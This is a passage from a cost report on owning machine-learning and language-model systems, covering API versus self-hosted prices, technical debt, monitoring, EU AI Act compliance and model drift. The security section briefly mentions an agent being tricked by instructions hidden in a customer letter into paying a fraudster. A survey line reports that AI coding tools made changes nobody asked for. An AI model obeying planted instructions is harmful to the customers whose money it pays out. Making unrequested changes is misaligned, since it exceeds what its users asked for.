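API prices have since fallen enough to reverse the study's result. Peng and colleagues note that a discount of about 45% on the API bill would make the two options cost the same. At Opus 5.5's current prices, including $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads (half what the earlier caching example assumed), the developer's tokens would cost $3,988, or 55% less than in the study. With repair time included, the API total is $4,977, which is 15% below the shared local model's $5,859. This assumes that Opus 5.5 would use as many tokens and need as many repairs as the older versions. Renting B200s has also become more expensive since the study, which increases the API's cost advantage.

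The study did not test renting GLM through an API. Its price table lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the developer's 906 million tokens would have cost $1,283 without any discount for caching. That is half the price of the shared slice, with no cluster to maintain. With the same repair time, the total would be $3,689, the lowest of all. However, Pegatron wanted to keep the code on its own network, and using an API would have sent it outside.

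### Who should run their own model

The case for running a model oneself is strongest for a large firm with constant traffic. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that would cost about $6 million a year through a closed model's API and about $200,000 on the firm's own hardware. The estimate excludes the cost of engineers, model development and shared systems, and it uses the API's list price. But the difference would pay for 25 engineers, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the firm's own hardware would be cheaper.

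*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a break-even time of up to 8,772 days (24 years) for a gaming card that handles only a million tokens a day, which is far longer than the card will last. At 30 million tokens a day, the break-even time falls to about ten months. Both figures count only hardware and electricity.

Sharing a cluster fills its idle hours, so each new user lowers the cost for the others until requests start to queue. For example, a cluster that serves programmers during the day can process documents at night. A firm with a single team has nobody to share with, and in the Pegatron study this made the local model the most expensive option.

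Running a model oneself is also more likely to be cheaper if the firm already employs people who run GPU servers. One more model may take them only a few hours a month. A firm without such staff has to hire, and half an engineer's time costs $115,500 a year, which would buy 11.5 billion output tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol.

The open-weight model must also do the job well enough, which a break-even table may not show. In Pan and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B breaks even with GPT-5 in 17.8 months, about half the time Qwen takes, but it scored 28 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. A fair price comparison includes the cost of the extra mistakes, which the firm can estimate by testing the model on its own tasks.

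Rules that keep data in-house can decide whether a firm runs its own model, as they can with owned hardware in general. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) names healthcare, law and finance as fields where firms often can't send data to an outside API. Falconer works for the data-software company Confluent, but in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) also reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries and still far from the norm elsewhere.

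If the data only has to stay in the country, an API may still be allowed, at a small extra charge. Anthropic charges 10% extra for processing in the United States, and OpenAI charges 10% extra for keeping data in a chosen region. On the insurer's $9,250 bill, that is $925 a year, much less than the cost of maintaining a server.

### Mixing one's own model with APIs

A firm can use both options. Pan and colleagues suggest running sensitive tasks locally and sending bursts of traffic to an API. A second Qwen server bought to handle one busy hour a day would replace only $224 of GPT-5 use a month and take 23 years to pay for itself.

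Large companies already mix models. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the American telecoms company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. If 40% of the tokens also went to open models, each dollar saved per million tokens would be worth $6.6 million a year. (A firm can rent open models as well as run them, so the 40% doesn't measure how much AT&T runs on its own machines.)

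Splitting work by difficulty is harder. Peng and colleagues used their records to simulate sending the larger changes to Opus and the rest to GLM. They pooled all 613 commits from both periods and applied each model's repair rate for small, medium and large changes. The last column shows the cost recalculated at Opus 5.5's prices.

| Work sent to Opus | Share of commits that are repairs | Cost in the study | Cost at Opus 5.5 prices |
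|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | $11,419 | $6,622 |
| Large and medium changes | 57.9% | $9,890 | $6,892 |
| Large changes only | 64.6% | $8,412 | $7,066 |
| None | 73.4% | $7,388 | $7,388 |

Each step towards the local model adds repairs. It saved money at the study's prices but costs more at the new ones, so this firm would do best to send everything to Opus if its rules allowed it. The simulation also sorts changes by their final size, which a firm can't know in practice before the work begins. Dividing the work by type, such as by sending all document summaries to the local model, is safer because a firm can test each type separately.

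A mixed system needs two sets of tests and someone to maintain the connection between the models, so the saving has to cover that work. At the dating company Tinder, it probably would. 机器之心 reports that Tinder's projected yearly AI bill rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July, and that it now sends some users' requests to open-weight models. If Tinder moved a tenth of that spending to models that cost half as much, it would save $500,000 a year, enough to pay two engineers.

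## Why does machine-learning software need so much maintenance?

Machine-learning software needs all the upkeep of ordinary software, and its behaviour also depends on data that its owner doesn't fully control. An engineer can usually trace which parts of an ordinary program a change will affect. In a trained model, a change to one input can alter any answer, so even a simple repair needs a lot of checking.

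*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues from experience at Google that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. It describes the problem as technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, in which the "interest" is the extra work that a shortcut causes later. The debt may be worth taking on to meet a deadline, but it grows if nobody repays it.

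The paper reports engineers' experience and doesn't measure maintenance costs. The IBM-based figures used earlier support its claim better for small projects than for large ones, because maintenance costs overtake implementation costs after 16 months in the bare-bones case but only after seven years in the full one.

### One change affects everything else

Sculley and colleagues call the basic problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets the weights of all the inputs together, so a change to one input can alter the weights of the others. Suppose the insurer's model relies on the word "invoice" and on the type of customer account. If a redesigned form no longer contains "invoice", the next round of training may give more weight to the account type. Letters that never contained the word could then go to a different department.

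Combining several models can make this worse. Suppose three models vote on each letter. Each gets 10 of 100 test letters wrong, but no two fail on the same letter, so the majority is always right. An engineer then improves one model until it makes only five mistakes. If a second model also makes those five mistakes, the majority now gets five letters wrong, so improving one model has made the whole system less accurate.

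**Correction models** cause a similar problem. Suppose the insurer starts selling car insurance, and its existing model wrongly sends many car claims to complaints. Training a small second model to correct the first one's answers is quicker than retraining the first. But if engineers later fix the first model, the second may keep changing answers that are now right. When several models each correct the one before, improving any one of them can make the whole system less accurate. Sculley and colleagues suggest training the original model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model.

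A model can also have users its owners don't know about. The insurer's finance department might find the model's output in a log file and use the number of complaints to forecast compensation payments. When the model's engineers change how it recognises complaints, the forecast changes too, and finance may spend days looking for the cause. Access controls prevent this, though somebody then has to handle requests for access.

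### Inputs that change or disappear

Models often use data that another team produces and can change at any time. Even an improvement to the data can make a model's results worse. Suppose the insurer's scanning software gives each page a confidence score that is always too high, and the letter-sorting model has learned to allow for this. If the scanning team corrects the scores, the model will keep adjusting for the old error until someone retrains it.

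Inputs that a model hardly needs are also a risk. Sculley and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, gives its model both the old and the new ones. New products get only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it was using. The company could have avoided this by retraining the model on the new numbers alone.

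Such inputs can accumulate when a team adds ten inputs together because the group improves accuracy, without checking which of them help. A team may also keep an input that raises accuracy only slightly and then have to maintain it for years.

**Feedback loops** occur when a model influences the data that it later learns from. If the insurer retrains the model on its forwarding records, and clerks sometimes deal with a misrouted letter instead of sending it back, the model learns its own mistake as a correct answer. Loops can also run through two separate systems. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page where one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving either one changes what visitors click on, which changes the data for both. Two investment companies' trading models can affect each other similarly through the stock market.

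### The code around the model

Most of the code in many machine-learning systems doesn't do any learning. Engineers write "glue code" to get data into and out of a general-purpose package, and the more they write, the harder it is to switch to another package. Sculley and colleagues write that a mature system "might end up being (at most) 5% machine learning code". The figure is an illustration, since they don't name a system or report a count of its lines. It also describes a share of the code, which may differ from the share of the cost.

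Data preparation can turn into a "pipeline jungle". An insurer might begin with one program that reads emails, then add another for scanned letters, a third that joins both to the customer database, and a fourth that repairs dates the third gets wrong. Each addition takes a day or two. After a few years, engineers have to run the whole chain to test a change to any part of it.

Code left over from old experiments adds to the confusion. Developers can easily test an idea by adding a switch to the live program, but ten on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. That loss is the only amount of money in the paper, and it came from a single failure, so it can't be used to estimate yearly upkeep.

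Settings are another source of errors, because engineers often check them less carefully than code. A model's settings might need to record that one input was wrong for four days in September, that another doesn't exist before October, and that a third isn't available in the live system and needs a substitute. In a mature system, the settings can have far more lines than the code, and a mistake in any line can waste a training run or make the live model less accurate.

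### What later studies found

Engineers elsewhere have described the same problems. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained live models in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. One described a "pipeline jungle" in which even simple changes had become very difficult. Seven raised problems with undocumented knowledge. At one company, nobody touched parts of a working pipeline because the main developer had left.

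One engineer interviewed spent a day and a half investigating bad results before finding that a colleague had run a notebook, an interactive document for trying out code, with the wrong inputs. At the $115.50 an hour used earlier, that investigation cost about $1,400. Another engineer spent two to three years developing a process for people to label live data. The sample may lean towards people with problems to report, because the researchers build tools for this kind of work and found participants through their own contacts and open calls in online groups. The interviews also don't show how common each problem is.

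Programmers sometimes admit to technical debt in code comments, such as "TODO make this code simpler". In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) used a program to find such comments in 318 open-source machine-learning projects and 318 other projects. They found admitted debt in 1.87% of comments in the machine-learning code and 0.92% in the rest. Configuration problems, such as guessing how long to train a model, made up about 12% of the debt they could classify in the machine-learning projects.

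A partial repeat found a much smaller gap. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 159 projects of each of three kinds:

| Type of project | Bhatia and colleagues | Selvanayagam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1.87% | 4.10% |
| Built on or for language models | – | 3.95% |
| Other software | 0.92% | 3.23% |
| Machine learning compared with other software | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |

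The newer study drew its machine-learning projects from the older one and used the same detection program, yet the rate more than doubled, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much debt a project has. The program also makes many mistakes. When Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of its detections in language-model projects by hand, 44% weren't admissions of debt. If the error rate is similar elsewhere, false detections account for about 1.8 percentage points of the 4.10%, which is twice the gap between machine learning and other software.

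Counting comments misses any debt that programmers don't notice or don't write down. A high count might even come from a careful team that records its shortcuts. The studies give moderate support to the claim that machine-learning code has more admitted debt, but provide little evidence of how much more work that debt causes.

None of these studies estimates the debt in money. Bhatia and colleagues cite earlier research in which repaying a debt could take as many hours as the original work. At that rate, fixing two weeks of a developer's rushed work would cost another $9,240. A firm would need its own records to know whether the rate applies.

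### What changes with a rented language model

An organisation that rents a language model no longer maintains a training pipeline, but it still has most of the other problems in a new form. They arise in the prompt (the instructions and text sent with each request), in the tools the model can use, and in retrieval, where software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

| Source of debt | With a rented model |
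|---|---|
| Entanglement | Returns in the prompt, where a new instruction can change unrelated answers |
| Correction models | Return as extra requests that repair earlier answers |
| Unknown users of the output | Just as likely |
| Unstable inputs | Return, and now include the vendor's model |
| Unneeded inputs | Return as outdated instructions and documents |
| Feedback loops | Disappear from training, but can return through retrieval |
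| Glue code | Returns as connections to tools and databases |
| Training pipelines and settings | Mostly disappear, though retrieval needs a pipeline of its own |

Suppose the insurer adds a line telling the model to treat any angry letter as a complaint. Angry customers also write about claims and bills, so some of those letters will go to the wrong department. A feedback loop could start if the model drafts replies and the insurer saves them in the archive used for retrieval, because a wrong statement in one draft could become the source for the next.

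*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* warned in 2018 that external models add to the cost of ownership. Renting a model makes the customer even more dependent on the vendor, who can change or withdraw it, because the customer can't keep a copy. Instructions written to work around a weakness in one version may be useless or harmful with the next.

*PromptDebt* (2025), a study of admitted debt in language-model projects, found that prompt problems were the most common kind of debt specific to such projects, and noted that long prompts raise the bill. For the insurer, 1,000 tokens of outdated instructions would cost $1,000 a year on Opus 5.5 without caching, or about $50 if nearly all of them came from the cache. The staff time needed to work out which instructions are still necessary would probably cost more.

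Selvanayagam and colleagues found 32 comments describing debt that earlier classifications didn't cover. These were 22.4% of the 143 comments the researchers could classify and 15% of the 211 genuine ones. Most concerned software the programmers didn't control, such as a workaround for a missing official tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for Claude 3. But 101 of the 159 language-model projects were tools and infrastructure, and much of the debt concerned training new models, so a firm that only rents a model may have a different mix of debt.

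Writing the surrounding code with AI may also add technical debt. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed 137 practitioners and interviewed 20 people. In the survey, 69% saw a risk to the overall design of their software, and everyone interviewed said AI had made changes they hadn't asked for. These are opinions about risk, and the time coding agents save may still be worth more than the repairs.

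### What reduces the debt, and what that costs

A fixed set of labelled test examples is probably the best first purchase, because it shows whether a change has made the answers worse. At $11.58 per letter, 500 test letters would cost the insurer $5,790. Running them through Opus 5.5 costs only $18.50, so the insurer can repeat the test after every change to the prompt. It also has to add new letters as its mail changes. Testing a whole data pipeline is more expensive, because engineers have to build a realistic copy of it and keep that copy up to date.

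Having a second engineer read each change is less popular. Several of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed thought it caught few errors. But one recalled a review that found reversed labels in the training data. The error would have lowered accuracy only slightly, and probably nobody would have noticed it otherwise.

A team can protect its model from changes to other teams' data by versioning the data, which means using a frozen copy until it has tested the new version. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a copy of a year's letters (250 gigabytes) costs only $60 a year. The larger costs come from maintaining several versions and from errors caused by old data.

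Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining the model with each input left out in turn, to find inputs that can be removed. For a small model with 100 inputs that trains in half a GPU-hour, this costs $150 at $3 per GPU-hour. If each training run cost $9,611, as in the five-year example, testing only 20 inputs would cost about $192,000. The test can mislead when two inputs contain the same information. Leaving out either one does no harm, but removing both might, so engineers should delete one and test again.

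The same test costs less with a rented model. The insurer can delete one instruction at a time and rerun its 500 letters, without retraining, for at most $18.50 per run.

Several teams can share a platform, which is a set of tested programs for loading data, training models and releasing them. Sculley and colleagues also suggest putting a common interface around each outside package, so that engineers can replace the package without rewriting everything connected to it. If a platform takes half of an engineer's time and saves a tenth of an engineer's time on each system, it breaks even at five systems. An insurer with a single model would therefore spend more time on the platform than it saved.

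Some technical debt isn't worth fixing. Most experimental models never go into use, and one engineer told Shankar and colleagues that ordinary software practices conflict with the speed experiments need. It makes sense to leave experimental code untidy, as long as somebody rewrites it before customers depend on it.

Whether to redesign a live system's pipeline depends on how long the system will stay in use. Suppose a tangled pipeline adds one day of engineering to each of 30 changes a year. The extra work costs $27,720 a year. If one engineer could redesign the pipeline in three months, for $57,750, the redesign would pay for itself after about 25 months. An insurer that plans to replace the system next year should leave the pipeline as it is.

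## What do monitoring, human review and legal compliance cost?

For an ordinary firm, paying people to check a model's answers costs much more than monitoring software. The insurer could record everything its model does for under $1,000 a year. Measuring the error rate to within one percentage point every month would cost about $33,000 a year in clerks' time, and having clerks check every letter would cost $375,000. Most systems have few legal duties specific to AI, but a small company that sells a system covered by the EU's high-risk rules could spend more on compliance than on development.

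### What an owner has to watch

An owner needs to know whether the service is running, how much it is costing, whether its inputs have changed and whether its answers are right.

A program can check that the service is running by sending the model a test request every five minutes and alerting an engineer if it gets no answer. That is about 105,000 requests a year. If each one included the insurer's full instructions and a sample letter, they would cost $1,787 a year on Opus 5.5, even without reasoning. A 100-token request with a ten-token answer is enough for this check and would cost $63 a year.

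Spending is also easy to watch, because the vendor records every token. The insurer normally spends $37 a day, so an alert at $75 would catch a program stuck in a loop.

Software finds changes in the inputs by comparing recent letters with older ones. It might track their length, their language, the share that are scans and how often they mention each product. This needs no labels, but the insurer can't use it to find out whether the model is getting the new letters wrong.

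False alarms are probably the main cost of monitoring inputs. Suppose the insurer tracks 20 measures every working day, and chance sets off each alarm 5% of the time. It will get one false alarm a day on average. If an engineer spends half an hour on each, at $115.50 an hour, the alarms will cost the insurer about $14,400 a year, more than it spends on the model's tokens. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would leave five false alarms a year, costing about $290, but the insurer would take longer to notice real changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry writing, found no principled way to make this trade-off and no widely accepted standard for monitoring.

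### Why correctness is the expensive part

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that calculating a model's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its predictions with. In live use, those answers often arrive late or not at all. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If a factory repairs a machine because a model predicts a breakdown, nobody finds out whether it would have broken down without the repair.

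Some methods try to detect a failing model without knowing the correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which checks for unusual disagreement between slightly different versions of a model on new data. It is designed to ignore harmless changes in the data. The researchers tested it on artificial, image and healthcare data, but its detection rate varied between runs, so it needs careful tuning at the start. An owner can use such an alarm to decide when to check more answers, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

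Most owners therefore have to buy correct answers by having people check a random sample. For an error rate near $p$ and a margin of error $m$, with 95% confidence, the number of cases is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

With an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 letters. At the clerks' rates used earlier, checking the model's answer costs $1.50 per letter, and reading the letter without seeing the answer costs $5.

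| Margin of error | Letters per check | One check at $1.50 a letter | Monthly checks for a year at $1.50 | Monthly checks for a year at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 457 | $686 | $8,226 | $27,420 |
| 1 point | 1,825 | $2,738 | $32,850 | $109,500 |
| 0.5 points | 7,300 | $10,950 | $131,400 | $438,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the cost. The $5 method is more reliable, because clerks can't defer to an answer they haven't seen.

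Even a sample of 1,825 letters a month will miss small changes in the error rate. Two such samples have to differ by about 1.4 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so a rise from 5% to 6% could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. The insurer can save money by deciding in advance what error rate it would act on. If it would only retrain the model or change its prompt once errors reached 10%, a sample of 200 letters a month, with a margin of error of about three points, would probably be enough and would cost $300 a month.

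### What monitoring tools charge

Monitoring tools for language models record each request, the answer and the steps in between. LangSmith, a tool from the software company LangChain, records each complete task as a trace. LangChain lists LangSmith at $39 a month for each seat (one named user), including 10,000 traces for the whole account. Further traces cost $2.50 per thousand if kept for 14 days and $5 if kept for 400 days, according to *LangSmith pricing at a glance* (2026), a guide from another vendor. Older articles, according to the guide, still quote 50 cents, a fifth of the current 14-day price.

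The monitoring service Langfuse charges for each unit it records. Each trace, each step within a trace and each score counts as one unit. It offers 50,000 free units a month, and its paid plans cost $29 and $199 a month.

The table prices these for the insurer's roughly 20,800 letters a month. The third row uses an assumed price for an ordinary log-storage service.

| How the tool charges | Example | Insurer's yearly cost |
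|---|---|---|
| Per seat and per trace | LangSmith, one seat, 14-day storage | $793 |
| Per unit recorded | Langfuse, two units per letter | Free |
| Per volume stored | 4 gigabytes of text at $0.50 a gigabyte | $2 |
| Free software on the owner's machines | Langfuse, with 5% of an engineer's time | $11,550 |

Agents can change which monitoring tool is cheapest. The 31-round software repair described earlier would be one trace in LangSmith, but about 63 units in Langfuse if every model call and tool run counted as a step. A thousand such repairs a month would fit within LangSmith's allowance but exceed Langfuse's free allowance.

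Self-hosting the free software rarely saves money at this size. The insurer would need to record about 4.5 million traces a year before LangSmith's charges matched the cost of 5% of an engineer's time. Privacy is a better reason to self-host, because the traces contain customers' letters. Langfuse uses the same storage engine in its hosted and self-hosted versions, while LangChain offers self-hosted LangSmith only on its enterprise plan, at a negotiated price.

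### Using one model to grade another

A second model can read each letter and judge whether the first model's answer is right. The grader reads about as much text as the first model did, so grading every letter with Opus 5.5 would double the insurer's token bill from $9,250 to $18,500 a year. Grading with Ergo would add about $1,800. The monitoring tool may also charge for grading. According to its documentation, LangChain counts each evaluator run as a trace, which would raise the insurer's LangSmith bill from $793 to $1,418.

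A grader can't replace human checks, because models often share mistakes. But it can reduce the number of checks if the insurer uses the correction for model bias described in the labelling section. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of letters, and the grader misses a fifth of those errors and wrongly flags 2% of all letters. With the weight $\lambda$ at 1, the insurer would need about 1,290 human checks a month instead of 1,825 for a one-point margin of error.

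At $1.50 a check, that saves about $800 a month. An Ergo grader would cost $150 a month, but an Opus grader would cost $771, which is almost all of the savings. At $5 a check, either grader would be worth paying for.

### When people should check every answer

The insurer's clerks currently check every letter, which costs $375,000 a year in staff time. Redoing the letters that the model gets wrong costs another $125,000, which brings the total to the $500,000 calculated earlier. This cost recurs for as long as the system runs and grows with the volume of mail.

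Checking everything is worthwhile if the errors it catches would have cost more than the checks. If $e$ is the error rate, $k$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches, $x$ the extra loss from an error that slips through, and $c$ the cost of a check, the condition is

$$e\,k\,x>c$$

If a check costs $1.50 and the reviewer catches every error, review saves money only when an error costs more than $15 at a 10% error rate, $30 at 5% or $150 at 1%. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the threshold at a 5% error rate rises to $37.50. A complaint that misses a legal deadline could easily cost that much, but a change of address delayed a day by misrouting probably wouldn't.

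The insurer could check only the letters where the model's confidence is low. If those are 10% of the mail and the model gets 30% of them wrong, checking them costs $37,500 a year and pays for itself if an error costs more than $5. As with labelling, the insurer would still need to check a random sample of the other letters.

Each correction made during full review is also a label. A firm that logs these corrections gets a running estimate of its error rate at almost no extra cost, though the estimate will be too low if clerks accept some wrong answers.

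### A scenario for supervising agents

Agents' actions need supervision as well as their answers. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, estimated the yearly cost for a large organisation whose agents handle alerts and faults in its computer systems. The organisation has 500 software and hardware components, which produce 36,500 such events a year.

| Item | Yearly cost | Share |
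|---|---|---|
| Inference: 1.68 billion tokens at €18 per million | €30,222 | 7% |
| Governance: two people at €135,000 each | €270,000 | 60% |
| Platform for rules, logs and simulated attacks | €150,000 | 33% |
| **Total** | **€450,222** | |

The governance staff decide what the agents may do, look after the data the agents use and audit the results. Goujon wants one person to write an agent's rules and another to audit them, so even a small organisation would need at least two people for part of their time.

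Goujon, an executive at IBM's consulting business in France, assumed every parameter in this scenario and states that none comes from a real system. His cheaper scenario costs €315,333 a year. His most expensive one costs €800,594, and in it the agents cost more than they save. All three scenarios leave out the cost of building the system.

The 60% also understates how much of the cost is human labour. Goujon sets aside €337,808 a year for reviewing the agents' actions, but deducts it from the savings instead of adding it to the cost. Including review brings the total to €788,030. Human labour accounts for 77% of that and inference for 4%, so halving the price of tokens would reduce the total by only 2%.

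### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A model that only sorts letters is probably not high-risk.

The most detailed cost estimate, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), predates the law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, they listed the tasks each proposed duty would require, priced the hours with standard tables from the German statistical office, and then discussed the results with industry and certification experts. The figures are for a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

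| Duty | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total for the five duties** | **€29,277** |
| Certification by an outside body | €16,800–23,000 |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year |

The five duties come to 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected this cost to fall by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700, because firms would do some of the work anyway and get quicker at it. Their estimate excludes outside legal advice and has no separate line for cybersecurity, which the final law requires.

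The study's summary doesn't make clear how much of the €29,277 recurs. It describes the labour part, €10,977, as annual, but the 17% is the whole amount as a share of a one-off development cost. If the full €29,277 recurred every year, its present value over five years would be about €133,000.

The oversight figure looks low for many uses. At €30 an hour, €7,764 buys about 259 hours a year, or one hour per working day. That may be enough for someone to watch a dashboard, but not to review every loan application.

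A quality management system (a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) is by far the largest cost. It costs €518,000 to €655,000 over five years, in present value. A start-up with one product would bear all of that, while a company with ten high-risk products could spread most of it across them, at roughly €52,000 to €65,000 each.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the estimate to €3.1 billion.

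CEPS is right about the total. The Center's other warning, that a small business could pay up to €400,000, is more accurate, because the figure is roughly the highest set-up cost of a quality management system plus one year's upkeep. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) records the European Commission's answer that most companies making AI systems already have such procedures, so counting them would be misleading. This assumption is reasonable for a medical device maker, but less so for a new software company. Haataja and Bryson describe the Center as a US lobbyist in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, but also note that the Commission left some categories of cost out of its assessment.

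A later industry estimate is much higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put the yearly cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. Many developers may not need to pay for certification, because the Act usually lets them assess their own systems.

All of these numbers are forecasts, because the high-risk rules don't yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A firm planning a five-year budget now should include compliance costs for most of that period.

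### Who pays for compliance and audits

Under the AI Act, the provider, which is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, does most of the compliance work. The provider has to write the technical documentation and give customers instructions for use, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), and faces fines of up to €15 million. The organisation that uses the system pays mainly for human oversight, plus part of the provider's costs through the price of the system. An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use has both sets of duties, even if it rents the language model inside the system.

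Where the law does require an outside audit, the fee may be higher than the study's €16,800 to €23,000. Renda and colleagues warn that qualified certifiers are in extremely short supply and that certifiers' start-up costs could raise prices in the early years.

Banks bear more of the cost themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, recommends that banks validate a model before its first use. Independent experts examine the design and data, compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The bank should do this for a vendor's model too. If the vendor refuses to reveal its code or training data, as it may, the bank has to rely more on testing the outputs and again bears the cost of obtaining correct answers.

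The guidance gives no prices. If a validator who costs as much as a software developer spent two months validating a new model and two weeks a year rechecking it, the bank would pay $38,500 at the start and about $8,900 a year. These figures are an illustration, and a complicated model could take far longer.

The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and agents because they are changing quickly. A bank that uses a language model still has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, so it may spend more on its first language model than on a familiar credit model.

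### Security

An organisation has to control who can use the model, what data the model receives and what the model can do. When an organisation rents a model, the vendor protects the parameters and the machines. The customer still has to protect the letters it sends, the copies in its monitoring tool and its access keys. A thief with one of those keys can run up the token bill. An organisation that runs its own model also pays to keep the servers updated and to protect any parameters it has fine-tuned on private data.

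*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) lists cybersecurity and data governance among the duties for high-risk systems. European financial firms must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and covers incident reporting, resilience testing and risks from outside suppliers. For agents in banks, Goujon recommends an inventory of every software component, tighter control of passwords and keys, staged attacks and regular tests of the emergency stop. He doesn't estimate the cost of these measures.

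A rough budget for the insurer might include 5% of an engineer's time, at $11,550 a year, to manage keys, review who has access and delete old records. A yearly test in which outside specialists try to break in might add an assumed $20,000. Together they cost $31,550 a year, more than three times the token bill. If the insurer already tests its mail system every year, adding the model to that test should cost much less.

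Security costs more once the model can act. A model that only chooses a department can misroute a letter, but an agent that can also read customer files and issue refunds could leak data or pay a fraudster who hides instructions in a letter. The insurer could limit the agent to one customer's file at a time and require a clerk to approve each refund. At 3 minutes each, approving 10,000 refunds a year would cost $15,000 in clerks' time.

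## How fast do models go out of date, and when is an update worth its cost?

Models go out of date at different speeds. In the best-known study, some predicted as well after several years as they did at the start, while others worked for a year and then failed. A reasonable rule is to update a model once the errors caused by its age have cost as much as an update would. Customers who rent a model have less choice, because vendors typically withdraw a model 12 to 18 months after its release, sometimes with only two months' notice.

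### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate drift, the inputs change but the right answer for any input stays the same. This would happen if the insurer bought a rival whose customers write about boats. A letter about a boat policy's bill would still belong in billing, but the model would have seen few letters like it.

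In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. If the insurer moved refund requests from billing to claims, the model would still send them to billing.

Concept drift can cost more to repair because it makes some old labels wrong. The insurer could keep all its labelled letters after buying the rival and add some about boats, but after moving refunds it would have to find and relabel every refund request in its training data.

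Some drift isn't worth retraining for. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of an estate agent whose model predicts house prices but whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes, retraining the model hardly helps those customers. Retraining also won't help if customers start asking about harder cases while the training data stays the same, because it would produce the same model.

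### What "91% of models degrade" means

The 91% figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). They tested four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear model to a neural network, on each of 32 sets of dated records, for a total of 128 combinations. The records covered the weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

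For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments on past data. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of records ending on a random date, then tested it on records from a random later date. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a result of 2 meant the error had doubled. They reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

This is good evidence that ageing is common, but an owner can't use it to decide when to retrain. The paper doesn't specify how much the error had to rise to count as degradation. The models all predicted numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, so the result may not apply to models that sort letters or recognise images. The researchers also left out data with abrupt changes, which would probably have made the models age faster.

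Some models go out of date slowly. The errors of some models that predict patient traffic and weather hardly changed for several years, even though the patient data drifted. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. A slightly less accurate model that rarely needs an update may therefore be cheaper to own.

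Vela and colleagues also found that errors rose and fell over the year in models that predict flight delays and patient waiting times. An owner who retrains when errors are highest may therefore pay for an improvement that would have come anyway.

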